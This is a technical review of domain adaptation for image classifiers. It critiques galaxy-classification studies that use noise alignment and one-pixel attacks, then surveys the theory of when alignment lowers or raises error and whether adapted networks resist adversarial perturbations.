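With alignment, ResNet18 gained 23 points on the noisy images, but it also gained 10 on the clean ones, where there was no shift to correct. Ćiprijanović and colleagues attribute the gain on clean images to regularisation: the second loss kept the network from overfitting (memorising details of its training images), so it could train for longer. Some of the 23 points probably have the same cause. The change in the gap between clean and noisy accuracy is a better, though crude, measure of how much alignment helped with the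 noise. The gap shrank by 13 points for ResNet18 and by 10 for the small network, so the two benefited about equally, even though their gains on noisy images were 23 and 9 points. The small network's one-point loss on clean images is too small to mean much with a test set of about 7,000.

*DeepMerge II* maps which parts of an image contributed most to the network's "merger" score, with and without alignment. For one clean merger, the regularly trained network relied on the galaxy's outskirts, where collisions leave faint, lopsided structures. In the noisy version of the same galaxy, those structures had vanished, and the network relied on patches of noise instead. After alignment, it relied on the bright central region in both versions. This consistency is desirable, but a few hand-picked images can't establish that alignment generally produces it. The result also suggests a drawback, since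 an aligned network may ignore real information in the faint outskirts of clean images.

### What the one-pixel attacks measured

To imitate detector damage, Ćiprijanović and colleagues ran the one-pixel attack on 150 ten-year test images, with up to 80 rounds of search for each. After alignment, the attack changed the predicted class of 136 images. *Robustness of deep learning algorithms in astronomy*, their workshop paper (Ćiprijanović, Perdue and colleagues, 2021), reports the same number after regular training. Even if the attack had succeeded on all 150 images after regular training, alignment would have protected only 14.

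The spiral from the opening example is typical. After alignment, the network classified the galaxy's one-year image correctly, but changing one pixel of the ten-year image still made the network classify it as an elliptical.

A network with 72% accuracy should classify about 108 of 150 random images correctly, yet the attack flipped 136. Either the researchers attacked only images that the network had classified correctly, or some flips changed one wrong answer to another. Attacks also don't succeed this often on all galaxy classifiers. In *E(2) Equivariant Neural Networks for Robust Galaxy Morphology Classification*, Pandya, Patel and colleagues (2023) attacked a plain network trained on real galaxies in ten classes, with up to 200 rounds of search per image, and flipped only 3.6% of 3,542 images.

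Ćiprijanović and colleagues nevertheless concluded that alignment had made the networks more robust to pixel damage. They based this on how far the attack had moved each flipped image's latent vector. They reasoned that a longer distance indicates a more robust model, because the image has to move further to reach a wrong class. After alignment, the mean distance rose from 16.8 to 38.1 in ResNet18, a factor of 2.3. In the small network, where they used 134 images, it rose from 3.1 to 4.1, a factor of 1.3. They also say the search needed more rounds after alignment, which would be more direct evidence, but they don't report how many.

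The distances can't support this conclusion by themselves, because a latent space has no fixed scale. The output layer computes the score of each class as w·h + b, where h is the latent vector and w and b are learned numbers. Multiply every latent vector by 2.3 and divide every w by 2.3, and

$$\frac{w}{2.3}\cdot(2.3\,h) + b = w\cdot h + b.$$

All the scores stay the same, so the network makes the same predictions and is just as easy to attack, but all its latent distances are now 2.3 times longer. Ćiprijanović and colleagues warn against comparing distances between ResNet18 and the small network because the two have different latent spaces. The same warning applies to two separately trained versions of ResNet18.

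A second problem is that the attack always changes one pixel, so a longer distance also means that one pixel moved the latent vector further, which could be a sign of a more sensitive network. The network became more robust only if the distance to the border grew more than the effect of a single pixel did. Most attacks still succeeded, so it can't have grown much more for most images.

One way to correct for scale is to divide by another distance in the same latent space. The study also reports the distance between the ten-year and one-year versions of an image, which measures how far the extra noise moves it.

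| Network and training | Mean distance moved by the attack | Mean distance moved by noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, regular | 16.8 | 20.2 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18, aligned | 38.1 | 29.7 | 1.28 |
| Small network, regular | 3.1 | 6.7 | 0.46 |
| Small network, aligned | 4.1 | 8.3 | 0.49 |

Measured this way, the gain falls from 2.3 to about 1.5 for ResNet18 and from 1.3 to about 1.07 for the small network. Using medians instead of means gives 1.5 and 1.2. So there may still be a moderate gain for ResNet18 and little or none for the small network.

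Alignment also changes this yardstick. Regular training left the noisy images bunched near the merger region. Alignment spread them over all three classes, which in this case increased their average distance from the clean versions. Ćiprijanović and colleagues caution that this distance could shrink on other data. The ratio would then rise even if the network's response to a damaged pixel stayed the same.

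A better measure would compare the attack's effect with the distance to the nearest class border, or first bring all latent vectors to a common scale. Pandya and colleagues rescale the vectors this way when they compute their alignment loss, but only to keep training stable. They also compared the two sets of distances using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions coincide. It was 0.64 for ResNet18, but stretching the latent space would increase it too. The simplest measure is the share of attacks that succeed. Latent distance was a poor substitute for this in Pandya and colleagues' later experiments, where the network whose predictions were hardest to flip had a shorter mean distance than the plain network.

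### Weaknesses in the design

Each accuracy in the study comes from a single training run, and all runs used the same random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. The choice of seed can affect accuracy substantially. The earlier *Domain adaptation techniques* study trained its simpler network with ten seeds, and accuracy on noisy images averaged 57.0% without alignment (standard deviation 5.2 points) and 77.3% with MMD (standard deviation 0.6 points). In that earlier study's main results, which came from single runs, accuracy without alignment was 52.0%, so MMD appeared to add 24.6 points rather than the ten-seed average of 20.3.

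If the spread was similar in the three-class experiment, ResNet18's 23-point gain is far too large to be due to chance, but the small network's 9-point gain is less certain.

The two kinds of training differed in weight decay as well as alignment. This penalty, which pulls a network's weights towards zero, was 0.001 in regular training and 0.0001 with alignment. The stronger penalty may have been justified in regular training, because it counters overfitting and the regularly trained ResNet18 was prone to it. But too strong a penalty also lowers accuracy, so part of the ten-point gain on clean images may come from the weaker penalty. The weaker penalty could also have inflated the latent distances, because larger weights tend to produce longer latent vectors. Regular training with the weaker penalty would have settled both questions.

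Unequal tuning was already a problem in the merger studies. In 2020 the group searched for good training settings with alignment on, but ran no such search for regular training. *DeepMerge II* also found higher accuracy on clean images after alignment, with ResNet18 rising from 81% to as much as 92%. The paper attributed this first to imperfect settings and second to regularisation.

The copied mergers cause a different problem because the researchers made the copies before they split the data. As a result, a merger in the test set usually had a flipped or rotated version in the training set. Each merger image had four other versions, each with a 70% chance of landing in the training set, so the chance that none did is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. A network could therefore score well on test mergers partly by remembering individual galaxies. Both kinds of training had this advantage, so it probably inflated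 the accuracies in the table more than the differences between them. Some spirals and ellipticals may also have near-duplicates, since the galaxies come from two moments of the same simulation, about 700 million years apart.

The copying also made the target data unrealistically easy to align. Mergers made up about 10% of the original galaxies and 36% of the final collection, in both the clean and the noisy set. The proportions matched exactly because both sets contained the same galaxies. The noisy images were treated as unlabelled, but the researchers had used their labels to balance them. With real unlabelled images, they couldn't have copied the mergers because they wouldn't have known which galaxies were mergers. The labelled set might then contain 36% mergers and the new data 10%, and MMD would still push the two sets to match.

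Ćiprijanović and colleagues may also have used those labels to choose λ. They don't say whether they compared candidate values by accuracy on noisy images.

### The missing comparison with labelled noisy images

The most important omission is that the researchers trained no network on labelled noisy images. They had the labels, because they had made each noisy image from a galaxy whose class they knew. Training on labelled clean and noisy images together would have been the obvious alternative to alignment. It would also have shown how much of the remaining 16-point gap alignment could still have closed, and how much was due to detail that the noise had destroyed.

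The merger studies allow a rough comparison between alignment and training on labelled noisy images. In *DeepMerge*, a network trained on labelled noisy images classified 76% of new noisy images correctly, three percentage points less than its counterpart achieved on clean images. With other random seeds, the figure ranged from 73% to 76%. Alignment later reached 77% to 79% on nearly the same galaxies without any labels for the noisy images. Taken at face value, alignment did as well as training with labels, which is impressive.

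But the later network was already more accurate without alignment, scoring about 84% on clean images compared with 79% for the original. It received images in three colours instead of two, and the researchers had changed its layers and training. If noise lowered its accuracy by the same three points, training on labelled noisy images would bring it to about 81%, slightly above the result with alignment. Alignment therefore seems to have recovered most of the loss in this task, but the comparison can't establish which method is better.

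Training on noisy images alone can reduce accuracy on clean ones. The network that scored 76% on noisy images fell to 56% on clean ones because it labelled almost everything a merger. Another such network, trained with a different seed, reached 74%, so the result was unstable. Aligned networks did well on both kinds of image, but none of these studies compared them with a network trained on labelled images of both kinds, which would be the proper comparison.

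Ćiprijanović and colleagues justify alignment by pointing to cases where the noisy images have no labels. Nobody has classified the images from a new survey, and simulations never reproduce a telescope's noise and faults exactly. This is a fair argument for using alignment on real observations, but the experiment didn't test it, since its noise came from a known formula. The researchers also suggest that older, noisier images could help train a model for newer, cleaner ones. According to the workshop paper, the method would also work with labelled noisy images and unlabelled clean ones, but they tested only the direction from clean to noisy.

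### Larger differences between domains

Ćiprijanović and colleagues attacked few images because each attack takes a lot of computing, and they call for a larger sample. Their two domains share one type of noise at different strengths, and they expect more difficulty when the types differ. They also advise against MMD for very complex problems because it does not account for classes. If the new data contain a kind of galaxy that is missing from the training data, training with MMD will still push the network to match it to a known kind.

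The group had already run into such trouble in *DeepMerge II*, when it moved from simulated galaxies to photographs from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. The simulation supplied only 44 recently merged galaxies, which the researchers expanded to 3,000 images by flipping, rotating and zooming. The real mergers mostly had two bright cores, while many of the simulated ones had already settled down. Without alignment, the network was 50% accurate on the photographs, the same as guessing. MMD alone raised accuracy to 53%, and domain-adversarial training did no better.

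The researchers then started training from a network that had already learned to classify distant simulated mergers. With MMD alignment, the network reached 69% accuracy on the photographs, but its accuracy on the simulated images was 83%, down from 92% without alignment. A network of the same design trained on labelled photographs scored 96%. The photographs were therefore easy to classify with labels, and alignment recovered less than half of the accuracy gain that labels would have provided.

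Taking the classes into account did not reliably help either. The same study added two more losses, one that pulls labelled images of the same class together and one that rewards confident predictions on unlabelled images. On noisy simulated mergers, the smaller network's accuracy stayed at 77% with MMD and fell from 79% to 74% with domain-adversarial training. ResNet18's accuracy with MMD rose by one point. The researchers suspect that the extra losses interact differently in each network. Each loss also adds another weight to tune. After *DeepAdversaries*, they planned to try more sophisticated class-aware methods.

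Ćiprijanović and colleagues also point out that alignment can be combined with the other defences. Researchers could align an equivariant network, add augmented images to the training data, or use a network that represents its own uncertainty. They left all of these combinations to future work, so their results don't show how alignment compares with any of them.

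## When does alignment lower the error, and when can it raise it?

Alignment made the galaxy networks more accurate on noisy images, but the theory behind it predicts that it will raise the error in some cases. That theory usually starts from the upper bound on target error proved in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). Ganin and colleagues designed domain-adversarial training with this bound in mind.

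### The Ben-David bound

Let H be a set of classifiers, such as all networks of one design. For every classifier h in the set,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda^*.$$

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and the target error $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the shares of inputs that h misclassifies in each domain.

The divergence d(S,T) compares the source and target inputs without using labels. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two shares across all pairs of classifiers in H.

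The last term concerns the best single classifier for both domains. Add up the source error and the target error of each classifier in H, and λ* is the smallest sum. (The star distinguishes it from λ, the weight on the alignment loss.)

Some papers, such as *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019), omit the ½ because they define the divergence without the factor of 2.

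To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that attains λ*. On a target image, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. The share of images on which they disagree is at most ½d higher in the target than in the source. On a source image, they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these shares gives the bound.

The bound helps identify what affects the error, but it rarely gives a meaningful number. Ben-David and colleagues' theorem adds an allowance for estimating d from a finite sample. For a linear classifier on 256 latent dimensions and the roughly 24,600 training images per domain in the galaxy experiment, this allowance is about 1.9 at 95% confidence, which is already above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

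Alignment losses are also stricter than the bound requires. Shui, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond H-Divergence*, give an example with interleaved points. Suppose the source values are 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99, and the target values are 0, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The two sets share no value, so the Jensen–Shannon distance between them, which domain-adversarial training in effect minimises, is at its maximum of 1. But a classifier that splits the line at a single threshold would treat the two sets almost identically, because the shares below any threshold differ by at most two percentage points. Alignment can therefore penalise differences that would never have caused an error.

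A more serious problem is that the bound assumes a fixed representation, while alignment changes the representation during training. Johansson and colleagues prove that the divergence is no larger in the latent space than in the original images, and that λ* is no smaller. A classifier that receives only latent vectors has fewer options than one that receives the images, so its best combined error can't be lower. During training, the fall in divergence is measurable but any rise in λ* is not, because λ* depends on target labels.

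The relation between latent vector and label can change even under covariate shift, where every image keeps its label probabilities. Suppose spirals and ellipticals with similar colours map to the same latent point. If 80% of the source images at that point are spirals but only 30% of the target images are, the label probabilities for that latent vector differ between the domains. Johansson and colleagues point out that, in general, only an invertible representation, which never maps different images to the same point, avoids this.

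### Matching the wrong classes

In the earlier example of the swapped galaxies, the latent distributions matched perfectly, yet every target prediction was wrong.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows how alignment can create this situation from an easy problem. In its example, the source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and belong to class 1 if they are above −½. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and belong to class 1 if they are below 1½. A classifier that assigns class 1 to everything between −½ and 1½ makes no errors in either domain, so λ* is 0.

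Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both domains cover the interval from 0 to 1 evenly. But class 1 now occupies the upper half of the interval in the source and the lower half in the target. Any prediction at a given point is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a classifier's source and target errors always add up to 100%. The shift has raised λ* from 0 to 1, and any reduction in source error now increases target error by the same amount.

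Mapping each target input x to 2 − x instead would have worked, because the intervals would still match and class 1 would occupy the upper half of both. The two transformations have the same alignment loss and allow the same source accuracy, so training does not favour the correct one.

Johansson and colleagues give an example that resembles a misleading background in a photograph. Each input has two coordinates between −1 and 1, and its class depends only on the sign of the second. The two coordinates always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Each coordinate separately has the same distribution in both domains and predicts the source labels perfectly. A network that keeps only the second coordinate classifies every target input correctly, but one that keeps only the first gets them all wrong. Covariate shift holds and a perfect aligned representation exists,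 but neither condition determines which coordinate the network should keep.

In practice, the images' starting positions in latent space often prevent such mistakes. If a perturbation moves most images only a short way, the nearest source cluster is usually the right one. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, turn this idea into a guarantee for part of the target. They assume that the network maps similar inputs to similar latent vectors, that the classes are well separated, and that target inputs connect to source inputs of the same class. Alignment can also help without a good start for most images. It helped with the noisy galaxies, even though regular training misclassified most of them.

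### Different class proportions

Alignment also causes errors when the classes are not equally common in the two domains. Suppose the latent distributions match perfectly. The same output layer processes both, so the network assigns any given class, say A, to the same share q of each domain. If A makes up 50% of the source, the source error is at least |q − 0.5|. If A makes up 90% of the target, the target error is at least |q − 0.9|. Whatever q is, these two add up to at least 0.4. In general, with $\rho_S$ and $\rho_T$ for the true shares of class A,

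$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge |\rho_S - \rho_T|.$$

A network that makes no errors on the source would thus misclassify at least 40% of the target. Wu and colleagues prove this special case and illustrate it with cats and dogs. If half of the source animals are dogs but only a quarter of the target animals are, a network with perfect source accuracy and perfect alignment can classify at most 75% of the target correctly.

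Imperfect alignment relaxes the limit. Suppose the shares of the two domains that fall in any given region of latent space differ by at most V. The combined error is then at least |ρ_S − ρ_T| − V. In the 50% and 90% example, the network can therefore classify both domains perfectly only if the shares differ by at least 40 percentage points in some region.

The same calculation applies to the copied mergers in the galaxy experiment. If the researchers had balanced only the labelled images (36% mergers against 10%), the combined error under perfect alignment would have been at least 26 points. The aligned ResNet18 actually had a combined error of 52 points, 18 on clean images and 34 on noisy ones. The limit therefore matters most for networks that would otherwise be accurate, because a poor network's error may already be above the minimum without any harm from alignment.

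Zhao and colleagues derive a related limit in terms of the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$:

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2,$$

where Y stands for the labels and Z for the latent vectors, and the distance between the labels must be at least as large as that between the latent vectors. Their argument also compares true with predicted class proportions, but converting to this distance loses much of the strength. For shares of 50% and 90%, the label distance is 0.38, and with perfect alignment the combined error must be at least 7%, compared with 40% from the direct calculation.

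*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from a lower bound on the combined error that better alignment makes this error worse when class proportions differ between the domains. Strictly, the bound shows only that the minimum possible error rises. When the proportions are equal, Zhao and colleagues' lower bound is zero, but alignment may still succeed or fail, as *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) notes. In Zhao and colleagues' interval example, the classes are equally common in both domains and the combined error is 100%.

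Zhao and colleagues applied domain-adversarial training to four transfers between collections of digit images. Target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept improving. The collections differ in how common each digit is, which may explain the decline, but they also differ in appearance, so it could have other causes.

To isolate the effect of class proportions, Johansson and colleagues used the same collection of handwritten digits as source and target, then removed one digit after another from the target. Regular training should handle this easily because every target image looks like a source image. With domain-adversarial training, the target error grew steadily as they removed more digits. When the target digits had photographs as backgrounds, alignment helped at first, but with enough digits missing it did no better than regular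 training.

They then kept the aligned representation and retrained only the prediction layers on target labels. The error fell almost to that of a network trained entirely on target labels. The latent vectors therefore still contained most of the information about the digits, and the errors arose because alignment had moved some of the vectors into the wrong regions.

Wu and colleagues propose a looser form of alignment, which requires only that the share of target data in any region of latent space be at most 1 + β times the share of source data there. If class A makes up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, β = 0.8 allows each class to keep its own region, because 90/50 = 1.8. In their tests, this improved accuracy when class proportions differed and did about as well as standard alignment otherwise. But a larger β gives source errors more weight. At β = 0.8, a 5% source error can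 add up to four percentage points to the limit on the target error. Choosing β also requires some idea of the target proportions, and the looser rule can still match the wrong classes.

### Losing information that only the source contains

Noise and blur can erase a feature in the target images that is still visible in the source images. Suppose a network can classify 95% of clean galaxies correctly by their spiral arms, and 80% by their overall shape. Noise hides the arms but not the shape. The network would do best using the arms where they are visible and the shape elsewhere, with 95% accuracy on clean images and 80% on noisy ones. But latent vectors that record the arms would have different distributions in the two domains, and alignment penalises that difference. A fully aligned network would ignore the arms and score 80% on both.

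This is a good result for someone who cares only about the noisy images, since regular training might have relied on the missing arms and done much worse, but it is a loss for someone who needs one model for both clean and noisy images. The simulated mergers in *DeepMerge II* may be an example of this loss, as accuracy on them fell from 92% to 83% with alignment. In the noisy galaxy experiment, ResNet18's accuracy on clean images rose instead, so any harm from lost information was smaller than the benefit of regularisation.

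The network can also match the distributions in a worse way. It could keep using the arms to classify clean images but spread the noisy images over the spiral and elliptical clusters according to an irrelevant detail, such as a patch of noise. The alignment loss would be just as low, but the noisy images would get nearly random labels.

Johansson and colleagues include a term for such losses in their own bound on the target error. The term measures how much more the lost information matters for predictions in the target domain than in the source, so calculating it requires target labels. It is zero if the representation is invertible, and they suggest keeping it small by training the network to reconstruct its input from the latent vector. But an invertible representation can't make two domains overlap if their images don't, so aligning them may require losing some information.

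In simulation-based inference, an extreme loss of information is easy to recognise because the network's estimates return to the prior, the distribution of parameter values assumed before seeing any data. Elsemüller and colleagues cite earlier work in which stronger alignment made the network discard more and more of the observation until this happened.

### Why a lower bound can't guarantee success

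Pandya and colleagues motivate their alignment method with a different inequality, which they take from Shui and colleagues:

$$L_T \ge L_S - d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T).$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the source and target losses. A smaller distance between the latent distributions raises this limit, although they write that it lowers the limit and helps the model transfer. With a source loss of 0.2, a distance of 0.15 allows a target loss as low as 0.05, but a distance of 0.01 allows nothing below 0.19. The inequality only restricts how far the target loss can fall below the source loss. It doesn't guarantee transfer because it sets no upper limit on the target loss, so even a target loss of 5 satisfies it.

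The inequality also differs from the theorem it comes from. Shui and colleagues use the error rate and compare the joint distributions of inputs and labels, whereas Pandya and colleagues compare only latent vectors. Suppose the images carry no information about the class and look the same in both domains, and class A makes up 40% of the source and 60% of the target. A network that always predicts A has a source error of 60% and a target error of 40%. The latent distance is zero, so Pandya and colleagues' inequality would require a target error of at least 60%. It can fail in this way whenever the relation between latent vector and label differs between the domains.

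Even the original theorem is slightly too strong, since it requires at least 43% for this example. Multiplying the distance by √2, with natural logarithms, corrects it.

Shui and colleagues also give an upper limit on the error, with one part for the difference between the input distributions and another for the difference in how labels depend on inputs. Alignment in latent space reduces the first part, but they prove that it can increase the second. This is the same trade-off as the one between the divergence and λ*.

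### Noise, blur, a new telescope and a wrong simulator

The examples above give three conditions for alignment to work well. Each class should be about equally common in the source and target, the target should retain enough information for one classifier to work on both domains, and training should match most target images to the right class.

| Change | Similar class proportions? | One good classifier for both? | Matched to the right class? |
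|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise or blur | Yes, for the same objects | Yes | Usually |
| Strong noise or blur | Yes, for the same objects | Only for classes that differ in surviving features | Uncertain |
| New telescope | Often not | Often, for familiar kinds of object | Uncertain |
| Wrong simulator | Depends on the assumed parameters | Only if some informative features are simulated correctly | Uncertain |

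Mild noise is the most favourable case for alignment. In experiments, researchers usually add it to the same objects or to objects from the same generator, which keeps the class proportions equal across domains. Pandya and colleagues, for example, used balanced sets of digits in both domains. Real noise can also change which objects a survey detects, so the proportions may differ.

Blur affects some classes more than others. Pandya and colleagues blurred digit images of 32 by 32 pixels with a Gaussian two pixels wide, which softens thin strokes but should leave most digits recognisable. Without noise, a computer could in principle reverse a known Gaussian blur exactly. With noise, reversing the blur also amplifies the noise, so the finest details are lost in practice. Alignment could then help to separate round galaxies from elongated ones but fail to separate spirals with a central bar from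 those without.

A new telescope changes which galaxies are observed as well as the image quality. Pandya and colleagues trained on galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey and tested on images from the DESI Imaging Surveys. The DESI set includes galaxies about six times fainter and reaches greater distances, and one of its three colour filters is different. The researchers drew random samples from both surveys, which preserved any difference in class proportions, so covariate shift probably does not describe the whole change.

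A wrong simulator can change the relation between input and label. In the cosmic maps described earlier, gas smoothed out small clumps, so the network predicted too low a σ8. Alignment could train the network to ignore small clumps and rely on larger structures that both simulations reproduce. It could also match smoothed maps with high σ8 to unsmoothed maps with low σ8, the continuous version of the swapped-class failure. Elsemüller and colleagues found that alignment worked well against noise and contamination missing from the simulator, but could fail when the assumed range of parameters was wrong.

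### Allowing the relation between input and label to vary

If the relation between inputs and labels can change in any way, unlabelled target data isn't enough to determine it in the target domain. Ng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* that infinitely many combinations of inputs and labels fit the same target inputs. Their method allows changes anywhere in the latent variables, but its guarantee requires many different domains, more than twenty for ten latent variables.

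*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only one labelled source. It defines a set of plausible targets and trains the classifier for the worst of them, instead of aligning distributions. The researchers train a network on all the source data and keep its latent space. Then they draw ten random samples from the source, each a fifth of its size, and fit a simple classifier to each. Any weighted mixture of these ten classifiers counts as a possible relation between input and label in the target, as long as the weights are within a set distance of equal.

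Training then repeats three steps on the target images. The program moves each latent vector a limited distance in the direction that increases the loss. It gives more weight to those of the ten classifiers that the current model fits worst. Finally, it updates the model to predict the labels from the weighted mixture of classifiers for the moved vectors.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on images with misleading features. In Waterbirds, for instance, the background usually indicates the type of bird, but in the target it indicates the wrong type. The table gives accuracy on the target.

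| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA (portraits) | Colored MNIST (digits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| DANN | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| MMD | 45.1% | 27.7% | 2.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| The same, tuned without target labels | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |

Alignment lowered accuracy on the birds and portraits. Kim and colleagues say this is because alignment tends to align misleading features such as the background. Class proportions could also explain it. Each target is a single group, defined by one class and one misleading feature, so it contains only one class. Perfect alignment would then force many errors even without a misleading background.

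This design also makes the new method's results hard to interpret. A model that always predicted the target's only class would score 100%, so part of the gain may come from predicting that class more often. The main results involved tuning on a few labelled target images, which could directly encourage this.

The tests on ordinary digits avoid this problem because the target contains all ten digits equally often, but alignment can still do harm if the target sample is too small to represent its distribution. When networks trained on scanned postal digits had only ten unlabelled target images per digit, domain-adversarial training lowered accuracy from 60.4% to 51.1%, and MMD lowered it to 32.1%. With a hundred images per digit, domain-adversarial training raised accuracy to 74.8%, but MMD still gave only 57.6%. The new method reached 86.4% with ten images per digit and 90.3% with a hundred.

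Kim and colleagues did not test their method on noise, blur or simulators. It can work only if some mixture of the relations found in the source comes close to the true one. Random samples from a uniform set of simulations would all give nearly the same relation, and no mixture of them would contain physics that the simulator lacks. The results on Colored MNIST suggest the same limit, since the method reached only 7.5%, while one that also trained on target labels reached 73.1%.

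## Does adapting to one perturbation protect against others?

The galaxy experiments support the claim that a network aligned to noisy images does better on images with the same noise. This is easy to confuse with the broader claim that alignment makes a network more robust in general, so that aligning it to noisy images would also protect it against blur, compression or a dead pixel. The broader claim matters more to anyone who can't collect examples of every fault in advance.

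The case for general robustness is that a feature which survives one change in the data is probably less fragile than one which doesn't. A galaxy's overall shape, for example, survives both noise and mild blur. Karatsiolis and Kamilaris formalise this idea by writing a network's latent vector for an image x as h(x) + δ(x), where h represents robust features that both domains share and δ represents artifacts peculiar to one of them. The second network in their method learns to copy these vectors by minimising the squared difference, so its best output for each x is the average vector, which equals h(x) if δ averages to zero.

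The proof has a gap. Once trained, the first network always gives the same vector for the same image, so the average of δ for that image is δ(x), and a perfect copy would include the artifacts. Karatsiolis and Kamilaris concede that copying alone falls short of the ideal. They rely on batch normalisation to remove the artifacts, but that step depends on their mistaken assumption about correlations.

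Adapting to one perturbation may not protect against others, because an alignment loss responds only to differences between the two samples. If noise leaves a feature unchanged but compression would ruin it, the feature has the same distribution in both samples and adds nothing to the loss. Alignment could even make a network depend more on such features. For example, spirals might differ from ellipticals in fine structure and in colour. Noise hides the structure but hardly affects the average colour, so an aligned network would learn to rely on colour and might then do worse than the original network on images taken through a different filter. The one-pixel attacks are also evidence against general robustness, since they still succeeded on most galaxy images after alignment to noise.

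### Adapted networks under attack

In *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025) attacked networks that standard methods had adapted to new kinds of images. Their attack shifts every pixel value in small steps, each in the direction that increases the error, and keeps the total change below a limit. Their datasets included Office-31 (31 kinds of object from three image sources), Office-Home and VisDA (computer-generated source images and target photographs). The table gives target accuracy with and without the attack for CDAN, the class-aware version of domain-adversarial training.

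| Training | Office-31 | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAN | 88.2% / 34.7% | 68.9% / 34.5% | 79.0% / 48.6% |
| CDAN with adversarial training | 69.9% / 59.1% | 57.3% / 50.1% | 62.5% / 50.9% |
| CDAN, then a separate robust network | 88.0% / 87.4% | 66.6% / 66.6% | 77.0% / 76.9% |

A stronger set of attacks, AutoAttack, reduced plain CDAN's accuracy to 12.5% on Office-31. Adapting to a new domain therefore didn't make these networks safe against small deliberate changes. But the study doesn't report accuracy under attack for regularly trained networks on these three collections, so it can't show whether adaptation made the networks more fragile or less.

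Adversarial training, the usual remedy, adds attacked images to the training data. It raised accuracy under attack but cost between 12 and 18 points on clean images. Huang and colleagues explain this as a conflict over the unlabelled target. Without labels, training can only demand that the network give the same prediction for an image and its attacked version. For any network,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{attacked}} + \varepsilon_{\text{clean}} \le \text{disagreement} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{clean}},$$

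where disagreement is the share of images whose prediction changes under attack. Training can lower the disagreement by correcting the attacked prediction, but also by changing a correct clean prediction to match the wrong one. The second route raises the clean error, and the network's own pseudo-labels then reinforce the mistake.

DART separates domain adaptation from training against attacks. It first adapts a network in the ordinary way and freezes it. A second network then learns to reproduce the frozen network's predictions for clean images, both on those images and on their attacked versions. The attacked images can no longer corrupt the predictions used as labels, although any errors in the frozen network remain.

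The near-perfect results in the last row need some caution. On one Office-31 transfer, accuracy was higher under attack (94.7%) than without it (94.1%), which shouldn't happen if the attack finds the most harmful changes. The training formula also directs the attack at the frozen network rather than at the second network, which is the one being trained. If the tests did the same, they would have missed the second network's weak points. The second network was also tested on the same target images it had trained on, although it trained without their labels.

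Desale, Mishra and Sinha (2026), in *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, start from CLIP, a network pretrained on a huge collection of captioned images, and keep most of it fixed. In the first stage, they train a new output layer, and later CLIP's final projection layer, on clean and attacked source images with their true labels. In the second, the network labels the target images, and training continues on the source images plus the target images labelled with confidence above a threshold, which starts at 85% and falls to 70%. Although the title mentions reinforcement learning, they describe the method as "reinforcement-inspired", and in practice it is self-training.

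Under attacks that changed each pixel by at most 2/255 of the brightness range, ordinary domain-adversarial training scored 1.4% on Office-Home, and the new method scored 54.5%. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the scores were 11.9% and 77.3%. On VisDA, where the attacks changed pixels by up to 8/255, they were 0.4% and 59.9%.

Most of this robustness came before any adaptation to the target. On two Office-Home transfers, the first stage alone, which uses no target images, raised attacked accuracy from 1.7% to 48.9%, and adding the second stage brought it to 59.2%. The target images did more for clean accuracy, which rose from 56.8% to 68.4%. Small differences in these results may be due to chance. With the confidence threshold fixed at 70%, 75%, 80% and 85%, clean accuracy on one transfer was 60.6%, 52.9%, 56.0% and 60.6%, with no clear pattern.

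Neither study tested random faults, and performance under attack is a poor predictor of performance under them. As the flat-boundary example showed, random noise almost never points straight at a boundary, so a network that scores 1.4% under attack may still handle weak random noise well. Resistance to shifts of 2/255 also doesn't guarantee resistance to a dead pixel or a cosmic ray, which can change a value by more than a hundred times as much. Huang and colleagues also list their method's assumption of a known attack as a limitation.

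### Updating the normalisation at deployment

If adapting to one perturbation doesn't reliably protect against others, a model can adapt again whenever the data change. Test-time adaptation does this with the unlabelled images the model receives during use, and it usually doesn't need the source data.

The simplest form of adaptation changes only the batch normalisation layers. At test time, these layers normally subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation, both stored from the training data. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced the stored values with ones computed from the corrupted images.

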